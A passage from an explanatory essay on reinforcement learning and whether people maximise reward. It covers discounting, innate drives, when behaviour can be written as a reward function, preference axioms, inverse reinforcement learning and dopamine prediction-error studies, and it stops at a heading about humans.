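# Innate rewards in humans, and whether people maximise reward

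## What it would mean for a person to maximise reward

Reinforcement learning is a theory of how an agent, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, learns what to do from a signal of how good or bad its situation is. The agent tries different actions and comes to favour those that brought a better signal. Collins (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the name means different things in different fields. Cognitive scientists use it for the way animals, including people, learn to make choices that gain rewards and avoid punishments. Artificial intelligence researchers use it for a class of learning problems and the algorithms for solving them, and neuroscientists use it for a particular network in the brain.

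Some neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers now describe humans as agents that maximise reward. Whether they are right depends largely on what they mean. In one sense, the description fits almost anything that behaves consistently. In another, it means that reward is what people want most deeply, which many people would deny about themselves.

### The basic terms

A baby of about seven months sits in a high chair with a spoonful of mashed banana in front of her. She can reach for the spoon, chew her bib or watch the dog.

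In the theory, a reward is a number that she receives at a given moment and learns from. It might be positive when she tastes the banana, negative when the spoon bumps her gum, and zero most of the time. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers to situations, actions and outcomes. Her policy is her rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "reach when the spoon is close, otherwise chew the bib". The value of a situation is the total future reward she can expect from it. When she has the spoon in her fist, she tastes nothing, so the reward is zero, but the value of the situation is high because banana usually follows.

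In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) points out that reward in the theory is a number corresponding to the output of a system inside the brain, whereas psychologists and neuroscientists often use the word for the object or event, such as the banana. He also warns that the learning agent is only the component that learns from reward, not the whole animal. Its "environment" includes the rest of the body and the circuits that produce the number. So a statement may be true of this component but false of the baby as a whole.

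Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, which is called discounting. The discounted total reward from time t onwards is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Gₜ is the total, which theorists call the return. Rₜ₊₁ is the reward one step after time t, Rₜ₊₂ is the reward one step after that, and so on. k counts the steps of delay beyond the first. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much each further step of delay shrinks a reward. Since the baby cannot be sure what will happen, maximising reward means choosing the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over everything that might happen.

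Suppose the taste of banana gives a reward of 1 and takes three steps to get. She reaches for the spoon, closes her hand on the handle, and brings the spoon to her mouth. The first two steps give no reward. With γ at 0.9, going for the spoon is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Chewing the bib gives 0.5 immediately and nothing after that, so the spoon is the better choice. If γ is 0.5, the spoon is worth only 0.25 and chewing the bib is better, although the rewards themselves haven't changed. A γ below 1 also keeps the total finite when the steps go on forever. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

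The baby does not start out knowing any of these totals. One common way for an agent to learn them is to correct an estimate a little after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation she has just left, s′ the one she has entered, R the reward she received on the way, and V her current estimate of value. δ (delta) is the prediction error, the difference between what she expected and what occurred. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much each error changes the estimate.

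If α is 0.5 and all her estimates start at zero, the first taste of banana produces a prediction error of 1, and the estimate for "holding the spoon" rises to 0.5. At the next meal, closing her hand on the spoon brings no reward, but it takes her from reaching to holding the spoon, which she now rates at 0.5. The prediction error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the estimate for "reaching" rises from zero to 0.225. Over many meals, value spreads backwards from the taste to the grasp and then to the reach, so she can learn the right movement without being shown it.

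### Three claims in one sentence

"People maximise reward" can mean that people behave as if they were maximising some reward function, whatever happens in their brains. An observer could support this claim about a baby by watching her for a month and writing down a set of rewards under which her choices were the best available. The phrase can also be a claim about mechanism, that people learn from reward. In the baby's case, this means that reward signals in her brain change what she does later. Finally, it can be a claim about motive, that people aim at reward. This is true of the baby if she wants a spoonful of banana only as a means to the reward signal, or to the feeling tied to it.

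The first claim can be true of a newborn without the others being true. She grasps whatever touches her palm and sucks on whatever touches her lips. During one meal, she might behave exactly as if a spoon in the mouth had a reward of 1 and everything else had a reward of 0. Reflexes are enough to explain this, so a reward signal need not have taught her the movements, and she need not want a signal or a feeling.

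A person can also learn from reward when as-if maximisation fails. Suppose the older baby always gets two bowls at a time and forms a separate habit for each pair. The banana was cold on the days it came with rice, and the rice was lumpy on the days it came with pear. She now takes banana over pear, pear over rice, and rice over banana, even though each food is now the same every day. She learned each habit from reward, but no assignment of numbers to the three foods makes all three choices best. An observer could still describe her as maximising reward by letting the reward for banana depend on which food came with it. If observers can make enough adjustments of this kind, as-if maximisation becomes very hard to refute.

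Rats can keep doing what they have learned after it stops being useful. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made the pellets repulsive by following them with a drug that causes nausea. When the lever returned, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed far less, but those that had made 500 carried on much as before. Past reward explains why they kept pressing for food they would no longer eat.

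The difference between learning from reward and aiming at it is harder to see, because in a standard algorithm the agent learns from the same number that measures its success. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that these two roles are separate in natural agents, and compares reward with sight. Light on the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a cup is, but the estimate is about the cup, not the retina. Similarly, a sweet taste may raise the baby's estimate of how good banana is without being what she is after.

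On this account, the mind tries to estimate a further quantity, which de Font-Reaulx calls basic value, using reward signals as evidence. The ordinary learning rule can still produce correct estimates if the signal is right on average. It goes wrong if the signal is systematically misleading, as it would be if the target were healthy eating and sugar produced the signal. His argument is conceptual and shows only that a creature could learn from reward without aiming at it. Whether people learn this way is partly an empirical question, and the answer bears on wireheading, which means producing the reward signal directly, without its normal cause.

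A person could also aim at reward without learning from it, though this would be odd. A child might want only the sweet feeling she gets from honey, and work out from her parents' conversation where they keep the honey, even though having the feeling does not change her later choices. If she reasons badly, she will not maximise reward either.

### Reproductive fitness is something else

Biologists sometimes model animals as if they maximised reproductive fitness, roughly their success in passing on genes through their own offspring and those of relatives. None of the three claims about reward implies this. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found ripe fruit rewarding, which helps to explain why the baby likes banana, but her learning rule contains no term for descendants. She can still learn to reach for food that a parent has sweetened with a calorie-free sweetener.

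Adults more plainly fail to maximise fitness when they use contraception, or choose a career that leaves no time for children they could afford. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that natural selection built particular mechanisms for dealing with food, mates, kin and danger, and that people keep using these mechanisms where they no longer serve fitness. A childless musician is therefore strong evidence against fitness maximisation but almost no evidence about whether people maximise reward, since she may have learned from reward all her life.

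### From drives to a single number

The idea of reward maximisation grew out of animal psychology. Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats learned to escape from boxes, proposed in 1911 that satisfaction after a response strengthens the link between the situation and that response, and that discomfort weakens it. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Clark Hull explained this effect through bodily needs. In his theory, a need, such as a lack of food, produces a drive that energises behaviour, and whatever reduces the drive reinforces the preceding action. Neutral things that regularly accompany the reduction become somewhat reinforcing too. Hull would have said that the baby reaches because banana has reduced her hunger before.

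B. F. Skinner was the best known of the behaviourists, who sought to explain behaviour by what an experimenter can observe. He saw little value in explanations based on inner drives, and defined a reinforcer as any event that makes the preceding action more frequent. This definition works well in a laboratory, but it gives no way to predict what will reinforce a person before somebody has tried it.

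In the 1970s Harry Klopf, a scientist with the United States Air Force, objected to theories in which organisms mainly seek equilibrium. He thought that systems that maximise something are fundamentally different from those that seek equilibrium, and that they are central to natural intelligence. The Air Force funded a project to examine his ideas at the University of Massachusetts, where Barto and Richard Sutton began the work that became modern reinforcement learning. They and others combined trial-and-error learning with the mathematics of optimal control. Researchers brought the theory back to biology in the 1990s, when they noticed that the activity of dopamine neurons resembled prediction errors.

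The most general form of the idea is Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be adequately described as maximising the expected sum, over time, of a single number that the agent receives. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) credit the hypothesis to both Sutton and Michael Littman in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes it among the assumptions that have shaped the field.

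The reward hypothesis is about how goals can be represented, so it is closest to as-if maximisation. A person could accept it and still doubt that any such number exists in the brain, or that anyone wants it. The hypothesis is also disputed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that preferences must meet for it to hold. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* gives examples of goals, some involving risk aversion, that no reward function of the usual kind can express.

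### When a drive counts as innate

As Barto observes, the mathematics takes the reward function as given. An engineer can write one, but for animals, Collins considers what the reward function is to be a fundamental and often overlooked question. This matters for any claim that people maximise reward, because a theorist who is free to add a new reward for each thing people turn out to pursue can never be proved wrong.

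One way to limit that freedom is to start from innate drives, which act as reward or punishment without earlier pairing with another reward. Collins calls these primary reinforcers, and her examples include sugar, water, pain and some social signals. Money is a secondary reinforcer, since it becomes rewarding because of what it has led to. She puts gaining information and reaching a goal for its own sake in a more abstract group, and it is not obvious which of these a person has to learn to like.

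Five tests help to distinguish innate drives from learned ones. An innate drive should work before the relevant learning has happened, reinforce arbitrary actions that have no built-in connection to the outcome, have dedicated sensors or circuits, and appear across cultures. Its absence should also do harm.

Early appearance is the most direct evidence that a reward is innate. Newborns, for example, take readily to sugar water. But learning begins before birth, as a fetus swallows amniotic fluid that carries flavours from the mother's food. Some inherited drives also mature late, such as sexual desire, which emerges at puberty after more than a decade of experience.

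One way to distinguish a reward from something that only triggers a reflex is to test whether a person will learn an arbitrary action that produces it. A baby who sucks harder on a sweet teat may only be showing a response that sweetness triggers. If she learns to kick a panel because banana follows, the banana is working as a reward. Passing this test doesn't show that a reward is innate, since adults will also press buttons for money. An innate reward can also fail the test if the experimenter picks the wrong action. In the 1970s, Sara Shettleworth found that hungry hamsters readily learned to dig for food but hardly learned to wash their faces for it.

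Dedicated sensors are good evidence that the body detects something, but they don't show that it is rewarding. The eye has cells that respond strongly to long wavelengths of light, yet seeing a red wall isn't especially rewarding. Specialised circuits aren't necessarily innate either, because they can come from practice. Skilled readers use much the same patch of visual cortex as one another to recognise words, although writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a circuit for it. Curiosity, meanwhile, could be innate even though it has no sense organ.

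A drive that appears in every culture is unlikely to come from local custom, but people may still learn it from experiences they all share. For example, other people feed nearly every baby, so babies could in principle learn to like faces through feeding. Custom can also hide an innate drive. Many adults enjoy chilli, which activates nerve fibres that respond to painful heat, but this does not show that babies have to learn to dislike burning.

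The harm test works well for pain, since people born unable to feel it injure themselves badly and often. But the test is easy to misapply, because people can need something without having a drive to seek it. Everyone needs oxygen, but a person who breathes pure nitrogen can pass out with little warning, since the urge to breathe depends mostly on carbon dioxide in the blood. Sweetness does well on the other four tests but fails this one, because an adult who never tasted anything sweet again could stay healthy. That failure does little to weaken the case that sweetness is an innate reward, because a taste that once led people to scarce calories can outlast the scarcity. Money passes the button test, but this is little evidence that money is an innate reward, because learning completely explains the result.

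## When behaviour can be written as maximising a reward function

An observer can always write down a reward function that a given person maximises. For example, a man might put on his left shoe first, use the stairs, and check the stove three times before he leaves home. The observer assigns a reward of +1 to whatever he does in each situation and −1 to anything else. The man then gets +1 at every step, which is the most anyone can get, so his policy maximises the reward. Any departure from habit would reduce his reward at that step by 2.

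Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state this construction in one line:

r(s, a, s′) = +1 if a = π*(s), and −1 otherwise

Here a is an action, π* is the man's policy, and π*(s) is what he does in situation s. The construction requires a fixed policy that picks one action in each situation. If his choice depends on what happened earlier, the observer can include the past in the situation. If he takes the lift one day in five, the observer can give +1 to both the stairs and the lift, but equal rewards don't explain why he usually takes the stairs.

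The same construction works for a man who never checks the stove and for one who checks it until he misses his train. As-if maximisation is therefore compatible with any behaviour, so we learn nothing about a man from the fact that he maximises some reward function. The function also doesn't help predict his behaviour, because if he moves to a house with a different cooker, the observer has to see what he does there before filling in the new rewards.

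The claim that behaviour maximises a reward function becomes testable when the observer limits what the reward can depend on before watching the behaviour. For example, if reward can depend only on which food a baby eats, then a baby who chooses banana over pear, pear over rice, and rice over banana refutes the claim.

A restriction on the reward function can also rule out goals that more than one policy would satisfy. Suppose a couple are happy with fish on Monday and pasta on Tuesday, or the other way round, but not with the same dinner twice. Suppose also that reward depends only on the day and the dish. Fish then pasta must earn more than fish twice, so pasta must earn more than fish on Tuesday. But pasta then fish must earn more than pasta twice, so fish must earn more than pasta on Tuesday. These requirements contradict each other, so no reward function of this kind ranks both good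 plans above both bad ones. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recount a general version of this result. In any finite environment, there is some set of acceptable policies that no reward function can express if it depends only on the most recent experience.

### The conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for a reward function to represent all of them, and not only her favourite course of action. She has preferences between histories, which are sequences of her observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. A ≿ B means she likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B means she likes A more, and A ∼ B means she is indifferent between them. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives her A with probability p and B otherwise.

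Four of the five conditions, or axioms, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed expected utility theory in the 1940s. Completeness requires her to rank any two lotteries, even if only as equal:

A ≿ B or B ≿ A

A woman might be unable to rank a nursing job near her parents against a job as a cook abroad. If she were indifferent between them, an extra £100 a year for the nursing job should make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has no ranking of the two jobs. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives the more everyday example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which a person may have no common measure for.

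Transitivity rules out going round in circles:

if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C

Suppose a tenant is comparing flats at £800, £850 and £900 a month, each a little larger than the last. He ignores differences of £50 and takes the larger flat, so he prefers the £900 flat to the £850 one and the £850 flat to the £800 one. But he notices a difference of £100, so he prefers the £800 flat to the £900 one.

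Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility into two lotteries leaves their order unchanged. For any p strictly between 0 and 1:

A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C

The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either, because she cares about fairness. This violates the independence axiom. If she is indifferent between her daughter and her son getting the treat, the axiom requires her to stay indifferent after mixing each outcome equally with her son getting it, which makes the first a coin toss and leaves the second unchanged. An observer could restore the axiom by treating "got it by a fair toss" as a different outcome from "got it".

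Continuity requires a break-even point between a better and a worse outcome:

if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p between 0 and 1

Let A be a father's life with an extra £10, B his life as it is, and C the death of his child. If he would refuse the £10 whenever it carried any risk of C, however small, his preferences violate continuity. Few parents behave quite like this, since many will drive a child across town to save £10 on shoes, despite the small risk of a fatal crash.

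These four conditions hold exactly when there is a utility function u that assigns each history a number, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The observer can then define the reward for a step t, taken after a history h, as the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t means h followed by t. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened to her.

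A fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different futures. In terms of lotteries, it is

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

Taking the utility of both sides and rearranging gives a simpler form:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

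Putting t before A and B may shrink the difference between them, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but cannot reverse it. Promises can violate this by reversing a preference. On a free evening, a woman would rather go to a concert than cook, but if she promised last week to cook for a friend, she would rather cook.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the current step, such that

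u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Her preferences determine the rewards except for their scale, so doubling all the rewards leaves her preferences the same. Abel and Ho conclude that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to represent.

Bowling and colleagues don't count human irrationality as evidence against the theorem, because it is about goals and people can fail to act on their goals. As-if maximisation, however, is about behaviour, and adults violate several of these conditions in laboratory experiments. A theorist has to decide whether a violation shows an unusual preference or a mistake.

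### When a plain sum is not enough

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh begin with a weaker condition on time, called memorylessness. If two futures start from the same situation, the person ranks them the same way whatever came before. This isn't enough to make utility a plain sum of rewards. It gives

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

where τ is whatever follows step t, and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies the utility of everything afterwards. In the discounted total from the basic theory, this multiplier is the same γ at every step. Here it can vary from step to step, and can be greater than 1.

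Suppose a man spends a dull hour having a hearing aid fitted. The hour has a reward of −1 and doubles the value of everything he hears afterwards. If he then goes to a concert that would have been worth 3 to him without the hearing aid, his total is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so the fitting has gained him 2. If he only gets a phone call that would have been worth 0.5, his total is −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, so he has lost 0.5. He prefers the concert to the call with or without the hearing aid, so his preferences are memoryless. But his total isn't a plain sum of rewards, because in a plain sum the fitting would change the total by the same amount whatever came next.

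Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, additivity, to get a plain sum. Additivity makes every multiplier equal to 1, so a better morning followed by a better afternoon always makes a better day. The observer can also recover a plain sum for the man by including the hearing aid in the situation, so that a concert has a reward of 3 without the aid and 6 with it.

### A child with two toys

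A two-year-old strictly alternates between playing with a truck and a ball. Suppose each toy gives a fixed reward per turn. If one toy's reward is higher, she does best to play only with that toy. If the rewards are equal, alternating is as good as anything else, but so is playing only with the truck, so a fixed reward per toy can't explain why she alternates.

A reward that depends on boredom does explain why she alternates between the toys. Suppose the truck is worth 1 and the ball 0.8, and either is worth 0.5 less if she played with it on the previous turn. After the truck, the ball brings 0.8 and the truck only 0.5. After the ball, the truck brings 1 and the ball only 0.3. She therefore gets the most reward by alternating, which brings an average of 0.9 per turn, whereas staying with the truck brings 0.5 per turn after the first.

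A turn with the truck reverses her ranking of truck and ball, so her preferences violate the temporal condition if the situation includes only the toys in front of her. They satisfy it if the situation also includes the toy she used last. Bowling and colleagues discuss the same fix for goals like the couple's dinners, and for some kinds of risk aversion. Suppose luck determines whether a shopkeeper earns nothing or £100 in the morning, and he can choose to earn nothing or £100 in the afternoon. If he cares enough about ending every day with the same amount, he will close after a good morning and work after a bad one. A reward function can represent this preference if the situation includes the morning's takings.

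Such repairs quickly increase the number of rewards the observer has to set. Suppose the child sometimes stays with the truck when she is tired, or when her brother wants it. Each yes-or-no variable the observer adds doubles the number of situations. With only the last toy as a variable, there are two situations and four rewards, one for each toy in each situation. With ten variables, there are 1,024 situations and 2,048 rewards. If the child makes 30 choices a day, a week of watching gives 210 choices, so the observer has nearly ten times as many rewards to adjust as choices to explain. Many of the situations never come up, so their rewards could be anything. If the situation includes her entire past, it never repeats, and the observer is back to giving +1 for whatever she does.

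The boredom rule is better than this because it uses the same three numbers in every situation and could turn out to be wrong. Suppose she gets a doll that is worth 0.6 when fresh. Under this rule, boredom lasts only one turn, so either the truck or the ball is always fresh and worth more than the doll. If the rule is right, she will keep alternating between them and never pick the doll. If she does pick it, the observer can let boredom build up and fade over several turns, but that adds at least one more number to the rule. Each change may be sensible, but the more changes the observer makes after seeing her choices, the less those choices support the claim that she maximises reward.

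### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two reasons the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had for studying it in 2000. First, reinforcement learning might be a good model of how animals and people learn, in which case scientists need to know what the rewards are. Second, engineers might use rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour to build an agent that does well at the same task.

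Ng and Russell assumed that the expert behaves optimally, and looked for a reward function under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. They used the margin because every policy, including the expert's, is optimal if the reward is always zero.

Most later methods allow for some noise. They assume a person picks an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward she can expect after taking it. If Q is 1 for the truck and 0 for the ball, the child picks the truck about 73% of the time. The observer can then estimate how much more she values one toy than the other from how often she picks each. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the child doesn't choose the way the model assumes,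 the inferred rewards may differ from her actual ones.

More observations can resolve some of the ambiguity. A toddler who always walks to the kitchen may want a biscuit, or may want her father, who is cooking. Watching where she goes when he is in the garden would help, but if she still goes to the kitchen, she may wrongly think he is there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the problem that behaviour only partly reveals how an agent thinks the world works.

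Children pose another difficulty because their policies change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods that allow for human mistakes assume a fixed policy. Such a method could wrongly infer from a baby's early misses with a spoon that she wants food on her cheek.

### Telling wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p. The planner is everything that leads from her rewards to her actions, including her biases and forgetfulness, so her policy is π = p(R). They assume an observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

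A person's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, because p can output π whatever R is.

A man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day and says he wants to stop may be acting sensibly because he cares more about smoking than about his health, or he may care more about his health but give too much weight to the next ten minutes. He may also want nothing at all and smoke from habit. Asking him doesn't settle, in principle, which explanation is right, because his answers are part of the behaviour that each explanation has to fit.

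The same behaviour can even fit the opposite reward function. Suppose a reversed planner −p flips the sign of every reward before planning, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed planner with reversed rewards produces the same policy as the original planner with the original rewards. For example, a chess champion who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but always chooses the moves least likely to make her lose.

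Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards. Once a program can produce the policy, it needs few extra instructions to produce a planner that ignores rewards, or one that maximises a reward for following the policy, which is close to the +1 and −1 construction. The reversed explanation is also about as short as the sensible one.

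They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than these trivial ones, since it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of a person's wants and errors would have to specify how large that effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

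This part of the argument is weaker, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. A description of a person's actual wants and errors may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, since her brain is complicated too. The same reasoning might count against simplicity in physics, where a theorist could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. But these objections don't refute the basic result, because behaviour still fits every reward function if the planner is free to vary. They also do little to rule out the reversed explanation, because it differs from the sensible one by only a few instructions.

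The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with rival theories that make all the same predictions. The choice between them still matters to the smoker's wife, who has to decide whether to hide his cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann think people usually agree about one another's wants and errors because they share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can derive them from behaviour alone.

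### Starting from innate drives

A list of innate drives can limit the reward function in advance only if the evidence for the list is independent of the choices the theorist wants to explain. The five tests for innateness can provide such evidence. For example, they can support including sweetness and bodily harm without relying on observations of the man checking his stove.

The theorist must also specify how strong each drive is and how other things become rewarding through experience. Otherwise, she could explain any number of stove checks by making the fear of fire strong enough. She also needs a theory of how people learn and choose, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to any list of drives if the planner is free to vary. Evidence about the brain can help, since two planners may produce the same actions through different processes.

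If the list of innate rewards includes a drive for novelty, that drive should explain why the child gets bored with her truck. The truck should then keep her interest for longer if it starts making a new noise, and a toy she has never seen should draw her away from both the truck and the ball. If she still alternates between the two, the theorist cannot explain this by adding an innate reward for alternating between toys without independent evidence for it.

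## How the brain turns events into reward signals

To learn from reward, the brain must register whether an event was good or bad, then use this to correct its expectations. Neuroscientists know much more about the second step than the first. Most of what they know comes from studying cells that release dopamine, a chemical that changes the activity of other nerve cells and the strength of the connections between them.

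### Temporal-difference learning, trial by trial

The baby with the spoon learned by the temporal-difference rule, which Sutton and Barto introduced in the 1980s. The name refers to the comparison between estimates of value at two neighbouring moments. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe the rule as an extension of the Rescorla-Wagner model, in which an animal learns once per trial from the gap between the outcome it expected and the one it got. That model has no clock, so it cannot explain how an animal learns when to expect food. The newer rule calculates an error at every moment:

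δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time, and one step later a monkey gets a drop of juice, which counts as a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let all values start at zero. The value of waiting for the light stays low because most moments of waiting lead only to more waiting, so this example treats it as zero throughout.

On the first trial, the light brings no reward and has no value yet, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The juice ends the trial, so no further reward is expected, and the error when it arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The value of the light rises by half of this error, to 0.5.

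On the second trial, the error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The juice is now partly expected, so the error there is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value of the light rises to 0.75.

After many trials, the value of the light is close to 1. The error is then about 0.9 at the light and about zero at the juice. If the juice doesn't come, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A brain cell that carried this error would respond to juice at first and to the light later, and its activity would drop when expected juice did not arrive. *Dopamine as a temporal difference error* (Starkweather and Uchida, 2021) explains that if several steps separate the light from the juice, the error should first appear just before the juice and then move back towards the light over repeated trials.

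### Recordings from monkeys

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this rule with recordings from macaque dopamine cells, which Schultz had been making for more than a decade. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) outlines the task, in which a monkey pressed a lever when a small light came on and then received juice. Dudhabhate and Costa report that 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine cells followed the predicted pattern. These cells fired more after unexpected juice or a cue that predicted juice, kept their usual rate when fully expected juice arrived, and fired less when expected juice did not come.

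The drop in firing occurs when nothing happens in the outside world, so the cells must have access to an expectation that includes when the juice is due.

These recordings could not show that dopamine causes learning. A better test uses blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns little about a second cue added alongside the first. The prediction-error account explains this, because the outcome is no longer a surprise. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine cells in rats when an expected reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Other researchers briefly silenced dopamine cells and reproduced the effects of a disappointing outcome. These experiments are good evidence that, at least in rats, a dopamine signal changes later behaviour, although not all dopamine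 cells carry this signal.

### A signal of cause rather than error

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that earlier experiments could not distinguish prediction errors from a different signal. In their theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and an animal learns by looking back from an important event to whatever came before it more often than chance would predict. Suppose a tone sounds ten times and a drop of juice always follows, but another thirty drops arrive without a tone. The tone reliably predicts juice, but only a quarter of the drops followed a tone, so it is a poor explanation of why juice arrives.

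The team ran eleven tests in mice, using a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. They chose this region because support for the prediction-error account was strongest there. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, twelve seconds apart on average. The dopamine response rose over time in every mouse, whereas if dopamine carries a prediction error, the response should start high and fall a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response probably didn't rise because they were slow to learn that sugar is good.

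In another test, a sound came three seconds before the sugar. The dopamine response to the sound had already peaked by the time the mice began to lick in anticipation, although the standard account links the two. The researchers then lengthened the delay to nine seconds. With γ at 0.9 per second, the value of the sound should have fallen from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice learned to lick later, but their dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly. In a further experiment, two cues came in sequence before the sugar, and the researchers suppressed dopamine cells from the second cue until the reward. Their simulation of the temporal-difference rule predicted no learning, yet every mouse learned the task.

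These results are a serious problem for the usual versions of the rule. But anyone who applies the rule must first decide which situations the animal tells apart, such as whether the gap between trials is one situation or many. Jeong and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every such choice, but object that unlimited freedom to choose makes the theory unfalsifiable. An observer who keeps adding variables to explain why a child swaps toys also makes their explanation unfalsifiable.

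Later evidence is mixed. In mice, the dopamine response to a cue falls when extra rewards arrive unannounced, but not when another cue announces them. A temporal-difference model can reproduce this with a suitable representation of the time between trials, but the result is harder to explain with the causal model. But when Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024) weakened the link between one cue and its reward in rats, the causal model fitted the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model did (*Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*).

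### A circuit that subtracts

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that calculates the error. Their experiments on 74 mice have so far appeared only as a preprint and a conference presentation. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) reports other neuroscientists' reactions to the experiments.

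The team first replaced natural rewards with pulses of light that made dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens release dopamine. A pulse followed one odour on 75% of trials and never followed another. Over days of training, dopamine began to rise after the first odour and to dip when the expected pulse did not come. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. The first odour also came to excite nearby cells called D1 neurons, named after the dopamine receptor they carry. These cells behaved much like V in the formula, since their response to the odour grew with training but they did not respond to the dopamine itself.

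The researchers then activated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the D1 activity began and dipped when it ended. While the D1 activity stayed constant, dopamine settled below its baseline. The formula predicts this too, because if there is no reward and value stays at V, the error is γV − V = −(1 − γ)V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1. The animal keeps expecting a reward that gets no closer, so it has a small, continuing disappointment. The researchers estimated γ at 0.53 per second from the shape of the dopamine response.

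They also tested ordinary water rewards, using a drug to silence the same part of the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine cells then responded much more to water predicted by an odour, less to the odour itself, and no more than before to unpredicted water. This is what should happen if the drug weakens the expectation of water.

The work is good evidence that the mouse brain contains a circuit that can perform the required subtraction, but weaker evidence that mice normally learn this way. Kauê Costa told Mesa that the team measured changes in facial expression, and that showing an effect on choices would strengthen the case. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the causal model, said that the results do not "totally rule out" his account, which also involves a difference between successive values. Both groups might be partly right if the circuit subtracts but receives richer information about causes and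 timing than it does in simple models.

### What carries over to humans

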